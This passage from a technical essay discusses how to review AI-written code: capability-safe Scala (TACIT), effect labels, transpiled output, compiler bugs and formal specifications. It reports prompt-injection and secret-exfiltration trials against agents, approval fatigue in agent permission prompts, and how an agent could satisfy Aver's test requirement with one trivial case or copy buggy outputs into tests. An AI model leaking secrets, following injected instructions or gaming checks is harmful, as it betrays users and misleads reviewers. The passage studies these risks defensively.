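4. No reflection while the program runs.
5. Capability tracking is always on, including for changes to data, and so are checks for missing values.
6. Code can use global objects and functions only if their own implementation is safe.

Safe mode still allows exceptions, because events such as running out of memory can cause them anywhere. TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary failure values, which can be classified like any other value. As in Joe-E, an exception can't carry a capability.

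Odersky and colleagues assume that the model behind the agent may be actively hostile, and they distrust all the code it submits and every web page or file it reads. They want to stop the model from sending classified data anywhere it shouldn't go, and to stop prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text redirect the agent, from leading to actions outside the agent's capabilities. They trust only the Scala compiler, the capability library, the runtime and the local model that reads secrets. TACIT doesn't cover leaks through timing or what an outside command does once the agent has permission to start it, and it doesn't check that a program computes the right answer.

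It is still uncertain how reliable this trusted base is. Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language with statically tracked capabilities, but the tracking is experimental, and the software company VirtusLab notes that safe mode is available only in nightly builds of the compiler. Computer-checked proofs cover the underlying type system, but there is still no proof that safe mode provides the guarantees claimed for it.

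### The cost of passing capabilities along

Capabilities share a drawback with effect labels. If `rate` in the currency-quote program needs the rate service, `quote` and `printQuote` have to receive it too. Both functions also gain access to the service, although they only need to pass it on.

Odersky and colleagues have two answers. In Scala, a function can receive a capability implicitly:

```scala
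def quote(item: String)(using rates: Rates^): Decimal = price(item) * rate()
```

The compiler passes `rates` on to `rate()`, so nobody has to write it in the call. A reviewer loses little, because the signature still lists the capability.

The other answer is to allow global capabilities, which older capability languages forbid because any code could use them. In Scala, a function that prints to a global console has that console in its capture set, so it doesn't count as pure. Allowing global capabilities means existing programs need less rebuilding, but it suits reviewers less. An object whose code uses the console declares `uses Console` once for all its methods, so the declaration doesn't show which method prints. The more precise capture sets may exist only in the compiler, as with Koka's inferred effects. For code that people will review, we would accept implicit inputs but avoid global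 capabilities unless a tool displays the inferred sets.

### What the TACIT experiments found

To test safety, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a small software project with a directory of secrets, such as passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets, directly or by posing as someone with authority. Each model did all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with the secrets as plain text. The researchers counted a leak whenever secret content appeared in the agent's output.

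| Leaks | With `Classified` | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injection trials | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injection trials | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

Zero leaks in 131 trials is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2 per cent (3 ÷ 131, a common rule of thumb), and the trials are not fully independent because they reuse the same tasks and attacks. The better reason to trust the result is that the agent never receives the secret in readable form. The experiment mainly confirms that the implementation works as designed. It also shows how much the alternative depends on the choice of model, since MiniMax leaked the secrets in 8 of 11 malicious requests and Sonnet in 2.

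The protection didn't make the agents less useful here. Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of the ordinary tasks with `Classified` and 83.3 per cent without it. The researchers suggest that Sonnet often ran out of time in the unprotected version, or stopped to warn the user about an injection. MiniMax completed 90.0 per cent with `Classified` and 88.3 per cent without it.

On AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded across two other models. The agent booked the right hotel but, as the policy allowed, quoted reviews that recommended another one. The researchers describe the share of completed tasks as comparable with that of CaMeL, a system that tracks untrusted data while a program runs. That description is generous, because with the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53 per cent of the office tasks and 48 per cent of the messaging tasks, compared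 with CaMeL's 81 and 69 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two systems' completion rates were within nine percentage points of each other except on travel tasks, of which CaMeL completed almost none.

Agents also had little trouble writing the restricted Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. At most 8 per cent of their programs needed a second attempt at compiling. On the 300 programming tasks of SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax solved 41.7 per cent with TACIT and 43.3 per cent without, a difference of five tasks.

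On SWE-bench, safe mode checked the Scala programs that the agent used to search and edit files, but it didn't check the resulting patch. TACIT's guarantees apply to the programs an agent runs to do a task. A team that wants the same guarantees for the code it keeps would have to write that code in safe Scala too.

Under TACIT, people still need to review the library and the list of capabilities that an agent receives. The reusable part is about 1,000 lines, and the interface for each kind of task adds a few hundred. At 100 lines an hour, reviewing the reusable part would take ten hours, and it would need another review only after changes. The reviewer would need to know capability tracking well, but the job doesn't grow with the amount of code that agents write.

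### The payment example with capabilities

In safe Scala, the two functions from the payment example could have these signatures:

```scala
def fetchRate(rates: RateService^): Decimal
def chargeInEuros(account: Account, prices: List[Decimal],
                  rates: RateService^, gateway: Gateway^): Receipt
```

If `RateService` has only one method, which takes the name of a currency and returns a rate, the request to the second host (defect A) doesn't compile, because `fetchRate` has no general web client and safe mode provides none. The function doesn't receive the account number either. The copy of the environment (defect B) also doesn't compile, because `fetchRate` has no access to the environment in safe mode. It no longer needs that access, since `rates` already contains the key.

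An agent could still request wider access by adding `network: Network^` to the inputs of `fetchRate`. The function that calls `fetchRate` would then have to supply a network connection, and the diff would show the request at the function that would use it. This is more useful to a reviewer than a line in a policy file that gives the whole program access to a host.

`chargeInEuros` needs the account number and two outside services, so restricting its reach alone does not show where the number goes. The company could wrap the number in `Classified` and let only the payment gateway open it. The compiler would then reject any code in `chargeInEuros` that sent the number elsewhere, even if the function held a general network connection.

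Defects C, D and E remain because each makes a wrong charge through the gateway the code is meant to use. Capabilities can help with C if somebody thinks of the problem. Mettler and colleagues also describe a purse for an online game, whose transfer method rejects negative amounts. The programmer had to write that check, but Joe-E guarantees that no transfer can avoid it. The shop could likewise put one check in `gateway`, and a reviewer would no longer have to look for it in every function that charges a customer.

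Preventing the double charge (E) still requires an identifier with each payment. Nexus has values that code must use exactly once, and a permission of this kind would stop a function from charging twice in one run. But when a customer's phone repeats a request, the program runs again and receives a new permission. The choice of capabilities does not affect the rounding (D), because rounding involves no access to anything.

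### Grants that are too broad

A capability limits a function only if the caller passes something narrow. If forty functions all receive one object that holds everything, like `shop` above, a reviewer learns almost nothing from their signatures, and the program is nearly back to ambient authority. Agents may well write code this way because then no signature ever has to change, which is the same reason they may choose broad effect labels.

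Mettler and colleagues suggest making it easy to grant narrow access. For example, their queue has a method that returns a smaller object that lets other code add items but not remove them. In the shop, `shop.rates` could serve the same purpose. A compiler can't tell whether `fetchRate` ought to receive `shop` or `shop.rates`, but a reviewer usually can by reading one line.

TACIT leaves a similar decision to people. In its published interface, the agent's own program requests access to a specific directory or hosts, as in the call to `requestNetwork` above. Whoever sets up the library has to decide which requests to grant.

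### Library code that people trust

Some library code needs features that safe mode forbids. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a function that saves time by storing earlier results in a mutable table. Callers can't notice the table if the stored results all come from a function that always gives the same answer for the same input. The compiler can't confirm this, so the library's author marks the code `@assumeSafe` and takes responsibility for it. VirtusLab points out that code in safe mode can't use the annotation, so an agent can't exempt its own program.

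Like `unsafe` in Rust, the annotation is easy to search for, but it records only someone's belief that the code is safe. If that belief is wrong, the fault also affects programs that compile in safe mode without warnings.

Experts sometimes misjudge which library methods are safe. A security review of a browser written in E, an older capability language, found that several methods E's designers had considered safe broke the rules. Mettler and colleagues say they were more cautious with Joe-E but may have made similar mistakes, and they call the difficulty of vetting methods a substantial weakness. A team should therefore have a specialist approve each new `@assumeSafe`, especially if an agent suggested it.

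### Approval by habit

Many systems leave the user to decide about access when a program asks for it. Android did this by showing a list of permissions when the user installed an app. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that most users paid no attention to these lists.

Coding agents have repeated this on a larger scale, because they can ask for approval many times in an hour. By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the result as approval fatigue, where people approve requests without looking at them closely. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users were approving 93 per cent of the prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

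If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Tests with known dangerous commands are more informative. Hyrax reports one in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands. Hightower (2026) attributes the test to Anthropic, which used such results to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Even so, the figures are low enough that designers shouldn't count on prompts to catch many dangerous commands.

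Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, a far higher rate than for single commands. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, such as the order of the work, so comparing the two rates isn't a fair test of attention. But a person who sees a plan can compare it with what they asked for. The planning stage seems a better time to ask whether a task should have access to the payment gateway than the middle of the work, when the question comes after dozens of other prompts that day.

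Mell, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QUASAR*, try to reduce the number of interruptions. Their language, Quasar, separates internal code, which only computes, from external calls, which affect the outside world or consult another model. A model writes the program in a subset of Python, and a compiler translates it. The program then runs in rounds:

1. Quasar runs the internal code until it can't continue without the result of an external call.
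2. It collects all the external calls whose inputs are known and asks the user about them together.
3. If the user agrees, it makes the calls, puts the results into the program and starts again. If the user refuses, the program stops.

Suppose a program fetches three exchange rates and then emails a total. With one prompt per call, the user answers four prompts. In Quasar, the user answers two, one for the three fetches and one for the email, which depends on the rates.

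Quasar reduced the number of interactions by 26 per cent on average on image questions and AgentDojo tasks. Only 50 per cent of the image questions and 57 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks had calls that could go into one batch, and on those the reductions were 53 and 44 per cent respectively. On 80 research tasks, each involving around a hundred documents, the reduction was 97 per cent.

Mell and colleagues counted interruptions and didn't test whether people made better decisions. The program makes the same external calls as before, so a user who used to click forty times may now approve forty calls with one click. A batch could make an odd request easier to spot if the tool groups calls by destination and the other 39 go to the same host, but a long list could also make it easier to overlook. An experiment with planted dangerous calls, like the one Hyrax reports, could show which effect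 is larger.

Capabilities could remove many of these permission prompts. If the user grants access to a directory and two hosts at the start of a task, the agent can use them without asking and gets an error if it tries to reach anything else. The user then has to choose the limits in advance instead of answering prompts. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new kind of access. People who tire of that will be tempted to grant too much at the start.

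## Choosing which text the reviewer reads

An effect label or a capability helps only a reviewer who can see it, and the text that contains it may not be the text under review. If an agent writes Aver and the compiler turns it into Rust, a team that knows Rust may prefer to review the Rust. Someone who doesn't program may want a summary or a diagram. Each text depends on different tools and leaves out different information:

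| Text | What must be correct for it to match the running program | What the reviewer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the new language | Its compiler and runtime library, and any compiler that processes the output | Fluency, since few people know the language |
| Translated code in a familiar language | The familiar language's compiler and the runtime library that the output calls | Whatever the familiar language can't express, such as effects |
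| Summary | Everything the source depends on, plus the tool that writes the summary | Function bodies |
| Graph | Everything the source depends on, plus the tool that draws the graph | Whatever happens inside a node |

A reviewer who reads the translated code doesn't have to trust the transpiler, because any mistranslation appears in the code they read. This holds only if the team builds exactly the text that the reviewer approved. Corrections still have to go into the source, or the next translation will overwrite them.

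Reading both texts would be safest, but few teams have the time. In the workload estimate for the company that doubled its output, a careful reader already needed 6.2 hours a week, more than they had. If the translated code were 1.5 times as long, reading it too would add 9.4 hours a week.

Teżewski intends people to review the Aver code and deploy the Rust generated from it. NanoLang has a similar division. According to the project description that Willison quotes, its syntax is human-readable, and it is translated to C for native performance. When Willison asked a model for a NanoLang program, the first version didn't compile, and a coding agent fixed it using the compiler's errors and the project's examples. A reviewer of that program could read the NanoLang, which hardly anyone has used, or the generated C. Many more people know C, but they would have to find out whether the transpiler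 guards against undefined behaviour from signed integer overflow.

### What makes translated code readable

TypeScript is the established example. Microsoft's published design goals for it include producing output that JavaScript programmers would recognise as ordinary JavaScript, and they exclude aggressive optimisation. The compiler mostly deletes types. It normally keeps names, comments and the order of statements, so a reader can match the output to the source almost line by line.

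This becomes harder when the target language has no counterpart for something in the source. Older browsers had no `await`, which pauses a function until a result arrives, so TypeScript had to build the pause out of other parts:

```
const rate = await fetchRate();      // TypeScript

case 0: return [4, fetchRate()];     // JavaScript for older browsers
case 1: rate = _a.sent();
```

A function that uses `await` becomes a set of numbered steps that a helper runs in turn when the compiler targets an older version of JavaScript, but the `await` stays unchanged if the target is newer. Designers who want readable output should therefore choose a target language with close equivalents for most of their constructs, so that the compiler can always translate each one into the same familiar pattern.

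Bop is a language that compiles to Rust, and its documentation describes the output as intentionally human-readable. Each Bop function becomes one top-level Rust function. But the output relies on Bop's own library for values and operators, so a reader who knows Rust still has to learn how Bop adds two values.

A small change in the source should produce a small change in the output. Numbered names often prevent this. If a transpiler calls its temporary variables `t1`, `t2` and so on, adding one at the top of a function renames all the others, and the diff fills with lines that nobody meant to change.

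### One Aver function in Rust

The tests for Aver's Rust generator pair short programs with fragments of the output they must produce. One of the programs contains this function:

```
fn bucket(n: Int) -> Int
    match n >= 10
        true -> 7
        false -> 3
```

The Rust body is a single line:

```rust
if (n < 10i64) { 3i64 } else { 7i64 }
```

The generator has replaced the comparison with its opposite and swapped the two results. The meaning is the same, since every whole number is either below 10 or at least 10. But a reviewer who compares the texts has to reverse the condition in their head, and a wrong comparison sign is the kind of defect they are looking for. If an agent changes the 7 to an 8, the source diff marks one short line, while the Rust diff marks the whole body.

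Aver 0.9.3 translates `Int` into Rust's `i64`, a 64-bit integer. A reader of the Rust can therefore see that there is a maximum value, which the Aver source doesn't show.

In a manifesto for Aver, published in early 2026 under the name jasisz, Teżewski wrote that match expressions stay match expressions in Rust. One of the generator's tests still has a name reflecting this, but the test now requires an `if`, and according to a comment, both of the generator's modes use this form. Other tests have similar comments. A faster style of translation seems to have replaced a more literal one.

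The generator changes recursive code more. Aver has no loops, so functions often call themselves or each other. When two functions such as `isEven` and `isOdd` call each other, the generator replaces the direct calls with a loop that tracks which function comes next, so that a long chain of calls doesn't exhaust the program's memory. It names the loop `__mutual_tco_trampoline_1`. The generator numbers all such groups of functions in the module, so adding another pair could rename the loop for a pair that nobody touched.

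The output is otherwise fairly stable. Each Aver module gets its own Rust module, and functions keep their names even when those names break Rust's conventions, as `getName` does.

Run-time support code makes the compiler's output longer. A program whose only function returns the number 1 becomes five files. Most of this code is the same for every program, so a team could read it once per compiler version. But some of it is mixed in with the program's own logic. For example, the Aver line `Disk.readText("demo.av")` becomes a check for cancelled parallel work, followed by a call into the runtime library.

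The generated main file also turns off many of the Rust compiler's warnings, including those for unused variables and code that can never run. Generated code probably triggers many harmless warnings. But in the comparison by Improta and colleagues, unused inputs were among the most frequent findings in AI-written functions, and a reviewer of this Rust code can't rely on the compiler to report them.

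### Effects that disappear in translation

According to the same manifesto, Aver's effects are erased in the Rust and only the interpreter enforces them, but part of this has changed. The compiler still rejects an undeclared effect before it produces any Rust. In Aver 0.27.1, the generated program can also use the interpreter's run-time machinery if the team compiles it with `--with-replay`. One of the generator's tests confirms that the output can include a policy check on disk access, so a deployed program can refuse to open a forbidden file.

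The reader's problem remains, because a Rust function type has no place for a list of effects:

```
fn loadConfig(path: String) -> Result<String, String>       // Aver
    ! [Disk.readText]

fn loadConfig(path: AverStr) -> Result<AverStr, AverStr>    // roughly the Rust type
```

A transpiler could put the list in a comment, but the Rust compiler ignores comments, so nothing would keep the list accurate after a manual edit. To find out whether a Rust function reads the disk, a reviewer still has to search its body and everything it calls, in this case for `aver_rt::read_text`.

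A small language called jerd keeps the effects in its output. Ecosyste.ms' *jerd* reproduces its author's working notes, which list readable TypeScript as a goal alongside effects. In the design that he sketches, a function with effects receives two extra inputs. One holds the handlers, and the other, `k`, is a function containing the rest of the program. Code that reads a stored number and writes it back with five added would look something like this:

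```
set(get() + 5)                                      // source
handlers.get((v, k) => handlers.set(v + 5, k))      // output, simplified
```

Only functions with effects have the extra inputs, so a reader can recognise them from their first line. But each step is now nested inside the one before it, so a function with ten effects would be very hard to follow. The author also dislikes giving everything such an input.

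If people are going to review translated code, we would turn each effect label into one ordinary input:

```rust
fn fetch_rate(http: &HttpGet, currency: &str) -> Result<String, String>
```

A Rust programmer can read this without training, and the Rust compiler checks that each caller has an `HttpGet` to pass on. This would be only a convention in handwritten Rust, so the guarantee would still come from the source language. Signatures would also get longer.

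### When the compiler is wrong

Reviewers who read only the source rely entirely on the compiler, and a fault in Vyper's compiler shows how expensive that can be. When a smart contract pays someone, the recipient's code may run before the contract has updated its records, and that code can call the contract again. To prevent this, an author puts the same lock on several functions:

```python
@nonreentrant("lock")
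def remove_liquidity(...): ...

@nonreentrant("lock")
def add_liquidity(...): ...
```

While either function is running, neither should be able to start. But versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 of the compiler gave each function a separate lock, even when the source code named the same lock for both. During a withdrawal, a second call to `remove_liquidity` still failed, but a call to `add_liquidity` went through. On 30 July 2023, attackers used this to drain several pools on Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. The press estimated the losses at around 70 million dollars, and those who took the money later returned some of it.

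A reviewer of the source would have seen a correct lock, and a test that called the same function twice would have passed. Vyper's developers had removed the fault in version 0.3.1, well over a year before the attack, but contracts already on the blockchain kept their compiled code.

Readable output might have helped here, since it would have shown the two functions checking two different variables where the source has one name. A team that upgraded its compiler without changing the source, then compared the old and new output, would have had a fair chance of noticing. This may be the best use for readable translated code, because every changed line in such a diff comes from the compiler.

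Nobody can do this for every build, and the same problem arose when compilers first replaced handwritten machine code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) lists the methods that replaced human checking of each machine instruction. Three of them matter most here.

A **verified compiler** comes with a computer-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. Leroy described one for C in 2009. Every change to the compiler may require new proof work, so this approach is a poor fit for a fast-changing language like Aver, for which Ecosyste.ms listed 36 tagged versions about nine weeks after the project began.

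**Translation validation** checks each translation instead of the compiler. After each compilation, a separate tool tries to prove that the source and the output behave alike, and the build fails if the tool can't. To catch the Vyper bug, the tool would have needed a rule that functions naming the same lock must share it.

**Differential testing** runs the same programs, often random ones, through several compilers and looks for different results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 compiler bugs found this way. Most new languages have only one compiler, so there is nothing to compare it with.

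Aver has several ways of running a program, so a team can compare their results. The same examples can run in the interpreter and in WebAssembly, a format for browsers and servers. The generator also turns examples in the program's main module into Rust tests. But the interpreter and the generated Rust share a runtime library, which Aver's developers introduced to define the language's behaviour in one place. This prevents the two from drifting apart, but if the library handles a list wrongly, both give the same wrong answer and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

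More recently, Aver has added certificates for its WebAssembly output. A certificate states what the compiled functions compute and applies only to one exact file. A separate program checks it with the proof assistant Lean. The certificates give reviewers a good reason to read only the source, but they don't cover the generated Rust. In spring 2026 the README presented explicit intent as the language's central idea, while the README for version 0.27.1 puts certificates first and readability second.

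A team also has to confirm that the check ran. In the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, an audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and a report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. A release process that relies on certificates should reject a program whose certificate is missing.

The people who build these tools may not be able to verify them by reading the code either. Claude and Codex wrote Aver's interpreter and transpiler in Rust, and Teżewski admits in his manifesto that he can't verify all of it. He adds that he might have been able to if they had written it in Aver.

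### Summaries and prose

The summary that `aver context` prints contains each module's purpose, sample tests and design decisions, as well as signatures and effects. When space is short, functions with more tests and recorded decisions come first. This order makes sense for learning how a program is organised, but it can leave out functions with no tests and no stated reason, which a reviewer should look at. Functions with effects are especially likely to be left out, since Aver expects test blocks mainly for pure functions. A summary for reviewers should include every function in the change, or at least list the ones it omits.

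Summaries can also mix facts that the compiler has checked with unchecked prose. Aver's README contains a function, `processPayment`, with the description "Validates and records the charge." The function rejects an amount of zero and otherwise returns text such as `txn-50`. It has no effects, so it can't record anything. The compiler guarantees that the function has no effects but doesn't compare the description with the code.

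Prose matters even more in Universalis, which Meijer, in *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI*, designed for people who can write basic spreadsheet formulas. One of his examples works out what Alice earns on apples that she buys for `@B` dollars and sells for `@S`:

```
Alice made a profit of $[@D is (@S-@B)].
```

The reader can switch between formulas and values. With a purchase price of 10 and a sale price of 17, the brackets show `7 is (17-10)`. When a program chooses between two branches, the display crosses out the branch the program didn't take. These are good ideas for reviewers of any language, because people can often recognise a wrong number more easily than a wrong formula.

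The words around the brackets are a weaker guide. If Alice sells at a loss, the sentence still calls the result a profit. In another example, which converts files to PDF, the question, the explanation and the formula use three different names for what seems to be the same folder: `@dir`, `@src` and `@directory`. Automind, the system that runs Universalis, stores prose and formulas as separate entries and can display them in different notations. Two displays of one formula will therefore agree as long as the display code is correct, but the prose may still disagree with the formula.

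Translations of a program can also behave differently. Meijer gives SQL and Kotlin translations of a query that selects football players. The SQL version, which he offers only as an approximation, excludes players aged 18 or under. The Kotlin version, which he presents as the code that Automind produces, has no age condition. A reviewer who asked for the SQL because they know SQL would approve an age rule that the running program doesn't apply.

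### Code and graph in Weft

Weft, a 2026 language for connecting models, people and online services, shows each program as both code and a graph. In the graph, boxes called nodes do the work and lines carry data between them. Agents work mainly with the code and people mainly with the graph, and an edit to either one updates the other. A group of nodes can fold into a single node, so a program with a hundred nodes can show only five at the top level.

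Two rules describe what such a pair needs in order to stay consistent. Let `draw` turn code into a graph, and let `update` apply an edited graph to the old code:

```
draw(update(code, graph)) = graph
update(code, draw(code))  = code
```

Under the upper rule, a person who edits the graph and reopens it sees their edit and no other change. Under the lower rule, opening the graph and saving it without an edit leaves the code exactly as it was, including comments and layout. Without the lower rule, a colleague who moved a box and put it back could produce a large diff for someone else to review. Researchers call a pair of functions that follows both rules a lens. A designer can test the rules on thousands of random programs.

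The rules apply only to what both views contain. In Weft, a node's author writes its behaviour in a Rust file and its appearance, including the inputs shown in the graph, in a separate TypeScript file. Weft's compiler checks the types of connections, but a label in the graph can still mislead a reviewer about what the Rust code does. Some nodes also contain Python code, which a reviewer has to open and read.

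Descriptions outside the two views can also be wrong. Weft's README lists four nodes and four edges for its sample program, but the code makes only three connections. The README includes a warning that its authors wrote it in a hurry.

### The payment example in each text

The choice of text matters most for defect A, which sends the customer's account number to a second host. In Aver source, the signature contains `Http.post` and the body contains the address. The generated Rust has both the call and the address in the body, but nothing in the function's type points to them. A summary would include `Http.post` without the address. A graph would show a line from the account number to a second web request, which may be the easiest of these signs to notice. If the agent had combined both requests into a node called "Fetch rate", the reviewer would see only that the node takes an account number.

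The copied environment (B) is similar, except that a graph would help less, because nothing in the function passes the copied settings on.

A summary might reveal that negative amounts are accepted (C) if it includes a sample test in which a charge of minus one succeeds. The payment identifier (E) is missing from every text, but its absence might be easier to spot in a list of bare signatures than in two hundred lines of code. The rounding (D) is visible in the source and the Rust, but not in a summary without function bodies. An accountant could find it most easily in a view like that of Universalis, which would show €2.64 where they expect €2.63.

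## Stating the expected behaviour beside the code

An accountant who sees €2.64 on the screen can object only because they already know it should be €2.63. Some languages let programmers write the expected behaviour next to the function, as an example, a contract or a law, and a tool can then check the code against it on every build.

### Examples, contracts and laws for one function

These are easier to write for the payment example if the calculation is separate from the network requests. Suppose a pure function `euroTotal` takes a list of prices in US cents and an exchange rate in ten-thousandths, so that 0.85 is 8500. It returns a total in euro cents, or an error.

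In Aver's syntax, three examples might be:

```
verify euroTotal
    euroTotal([1000], 8500)          => Result.Ok(850)
    euroTotal([103, 103, 103], 8500) => Result.Ok(263)
    euroTotal([-5000], 8500)         => Result.Err("Negative price")
```

The top line is the test that passes with all five defects in place. The middle line fails if the function rounds each price (defect D), and the bottom line fails if the function accepts negative amounts (defect C).

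A contract states conditions for every call. Dafny is a language with a built-in verifier, and its contracts can also cover what a function may read or change and whether it finishes, according to Microsoft's *Dafny*. A simple one might look like this:

```
method EuroTotal(prices: seq<int>, rate: int) returns (total: int)
  requires rate > 0
  requires forall p :: p in prices ==> p >= 0
  ensures  total == Round(Sum(prices) * rate)
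```

Callers must satisfy the `requires` lines, called preconditions, and the function must then satisfy the `ensures` line, its postcondition. In other languages, a program may check such conditions each time the function runs, which covers only the calls that happen. Dafny tries to prove them for every possible call before the program runs.

A law relates results to each other, often without giving any of them:

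```
for all prices ≥ 0 and all rates:
    euroTotal(prices, rate) = euroTotal([sum(prices)], rate)
```

An order of three items must cost the same as an order of one item at their combined price. A function that rounds each price breaks this law, and a proof of the law would rule out defect D for every order. But a function that always returns zero also satisfies it. It is worth keeping both the law and the example with 263, because the law covers far more inputs but restricts the result for each one less.

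### What a proof leaves for the reviewer

Once a verifier has proved that the code meets its specification, the reviewer can judge the specification instead of reading the code. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that verification tools offer little help with that judgement.

This saves work when the specification is much shorter than the code. A sorting function needs two conditions: the result is in order, and it contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Those conditions stay the same whether the code is a ten-line textbook sort or several hundred lines tuned for speed. But the postcondition of `euroTotal` is nearly the same as its body, so reading it instead of the body saves a reviewer little work.

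One condition can also cover many functions. For example, the balance in a ledger should always equal the sum of the entries. Every function that changes the ledger has to preserve this, but the reviewer only has to read it once. *Intent Formalization* (2026) claims that one well-chosen condition of this kind can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

A proof covers only what the specification mentions. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers translated these to Python and ran the original tests, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. Dafny requires proof that a program eventually finishes, but the specifications set no limit on how long it could take.

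The reviewer also has to look for statements that the verifier accepted without proof. Google's zerocopy team is building a tool that lets developers write specifications for the proof assistant Lean in Rust comments. Slides from Lean (2026) describe blocks marked `axiom` for operations that the tool can't inspect. A reviewer could skip the proofs in such code but should read every axiom.

### Verify and decision blocks in Aver

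Aver puts examples and laws in `verify` blocks next to the function. `aver check` reports an error if a nontrivial pure function lacks one, though an agent can satisfy that rule with one easy case.

The README for version 0.27.1 still lists the case in which a charge of minus one succeeds. An agent that fills in expected results by running the function and copying its output will write a case like this for every defect it introduced. The line has some value because a reviewer can spot the problem without opening the function. If the reviewer changes the expected result to `Result.Err("Amount must be positive")`, `aver verify` fails until somebody corrects the code, which would be enough to catch defect C.

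Laws in Aver have a similar weakness. `aver verify` doesn't try random inputs. It runs every combination of the values that the author lists, up to 10,000:

```
verify euroTotal law roundsOnce
    given a: Int = [100, 500, 1000]
    given b: Int = [100, 500, 1000]
    euroTotal([a, b], 8500) => euroTotal([a + b], 8500)
```

All nine cases pass even if the function rounds each price, because at this rate whole dollars convert to whole cents. With the range `0..99` for both prices, the same function fails the law almost at once. Two items at 3 cents come to 6 cents if the function rounds each one and 5 if it rounds the total. A reviewer who reads only the law and skips the `given` lines would not know which range was tested.

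Aver can also export laws to Lean or Dafny, but exporting a law doesn't prove it for all inputs. According to the README, laws of certain shapes become universal theorems in Lean, while the rest remain samples or theorems about the listed values. In Dafny, an automatic prover attempts each law and may fail. Ted Neward notes in a catalogue of languages that the different ways of running one `verify` block can disagree, so a reviewer needs to know which ones passed.

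Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The Lean reference manual explains that `sorryAx` in this list means part of the proof is missing. `Lean.trustCompiler` means the result also depends on Lean's compiler. Reviewers should expect to see `Lean.trustCompiler` for Aver's ordinary examples, because the export has Lean check them by running compiled code.

A `decision` block records why the code is the way it is. For the rounding rule it could read:

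```
decision RoundTotalOnly
    date = "2026-10-05"
    reason = "The accounts round each order once."
    chosen = "Round the total"
    rejected = ["Round each price"]
    impacts = [euroTotal]
```

The compiler can check that `euroTotal` exists, but not that it follows the decision. An older version of the Lean exporter, on docs.rs, turns decision blocks into comments. A decision is therefore enforced only if a matching example checks it. The block still helps the next reviewer, who might otherwise take 263 for a mistake and let an agent "correct" it.

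### Negative amounts, rounding and retries

The contract above forbids negative amounts, so it would reject legitimate orders if a shop lists a five-dollar discount as an item priced at minus 500 cents. In that case, the condition should apply to the total instead. An agent that writes the contract on its own will probably make this decision without telling anyone. In Dafny, a precondition also moves the check to the caller. Prices that arrive from a phone could have any value, so the code that receives them still has to test them when it runs.

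For defect D, the example with 263 captures most of the accountants' rule but doesn't specify how to round half-cents. A single item at 10 cents converts to 8.5 euro cents, which Python rounds by default to 8, the nearest even number. An accountant may well expect 9. Adding the example `euroTotal([10], 8500) => Result.Ok(9)` would make 9 the expected result.

Defect E, the double charge, is harder to state because it involves two calls. No postcondition of `charge_in_euros(account, prices)` can forbid it, since two identical orders may both be genuine. The request first needs an identifier. Aver's README recommends modelling anything that must persist between effects as ordinary data, and a payment ledger is one of its suggestions. If `record` adds a request to a ledger, the law is roughly:

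```
verify record law retryChangesNothing
    given ledger: Ledger   = [emptyLedger, ledgerWithOneCharge]
    given request: Request = [requestA, requestB]
    record(record(ledger, request), request) => record(ledger, request)
```

A function that never records anything also passes, so the block needs an example in which a new request adds one charge. The law also covers only the shop's own ledger. If the program charges the card and then crashes before it saves the ledger, a retry will charge the card again. Preventing this requires the payment provider to promise to recognise the identifier, and a reviewer has to check for that promise in the provider's documentation.

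### Rules that AI reviewers may not know

An AI reviewer may not already know rules like these. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested this in three experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. The first used textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all five in every run. In the second, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude found three of these bugs in all five runs, one in four runs and one in none. The bug it never found was in a function that interpolated interest rates linearly, where the market convention is logarithmic. In every run, Claude raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

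The third experiment used four AI reviewers, each of which reviewed every function five times:

| Planted mistake | Runs that found it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Electricity bill | 20 |
| Boundary of the gas industry's day | 17 |
| Check digit of a ship's number | 15 |
| Fuel reserves of jet and piston aircraft, swapped | 5 |
| Medical code that cannot be the main diagnosis | 0 |

Claude not only missed the swapped fuel reserves but defended them as the official rule in all five runs.

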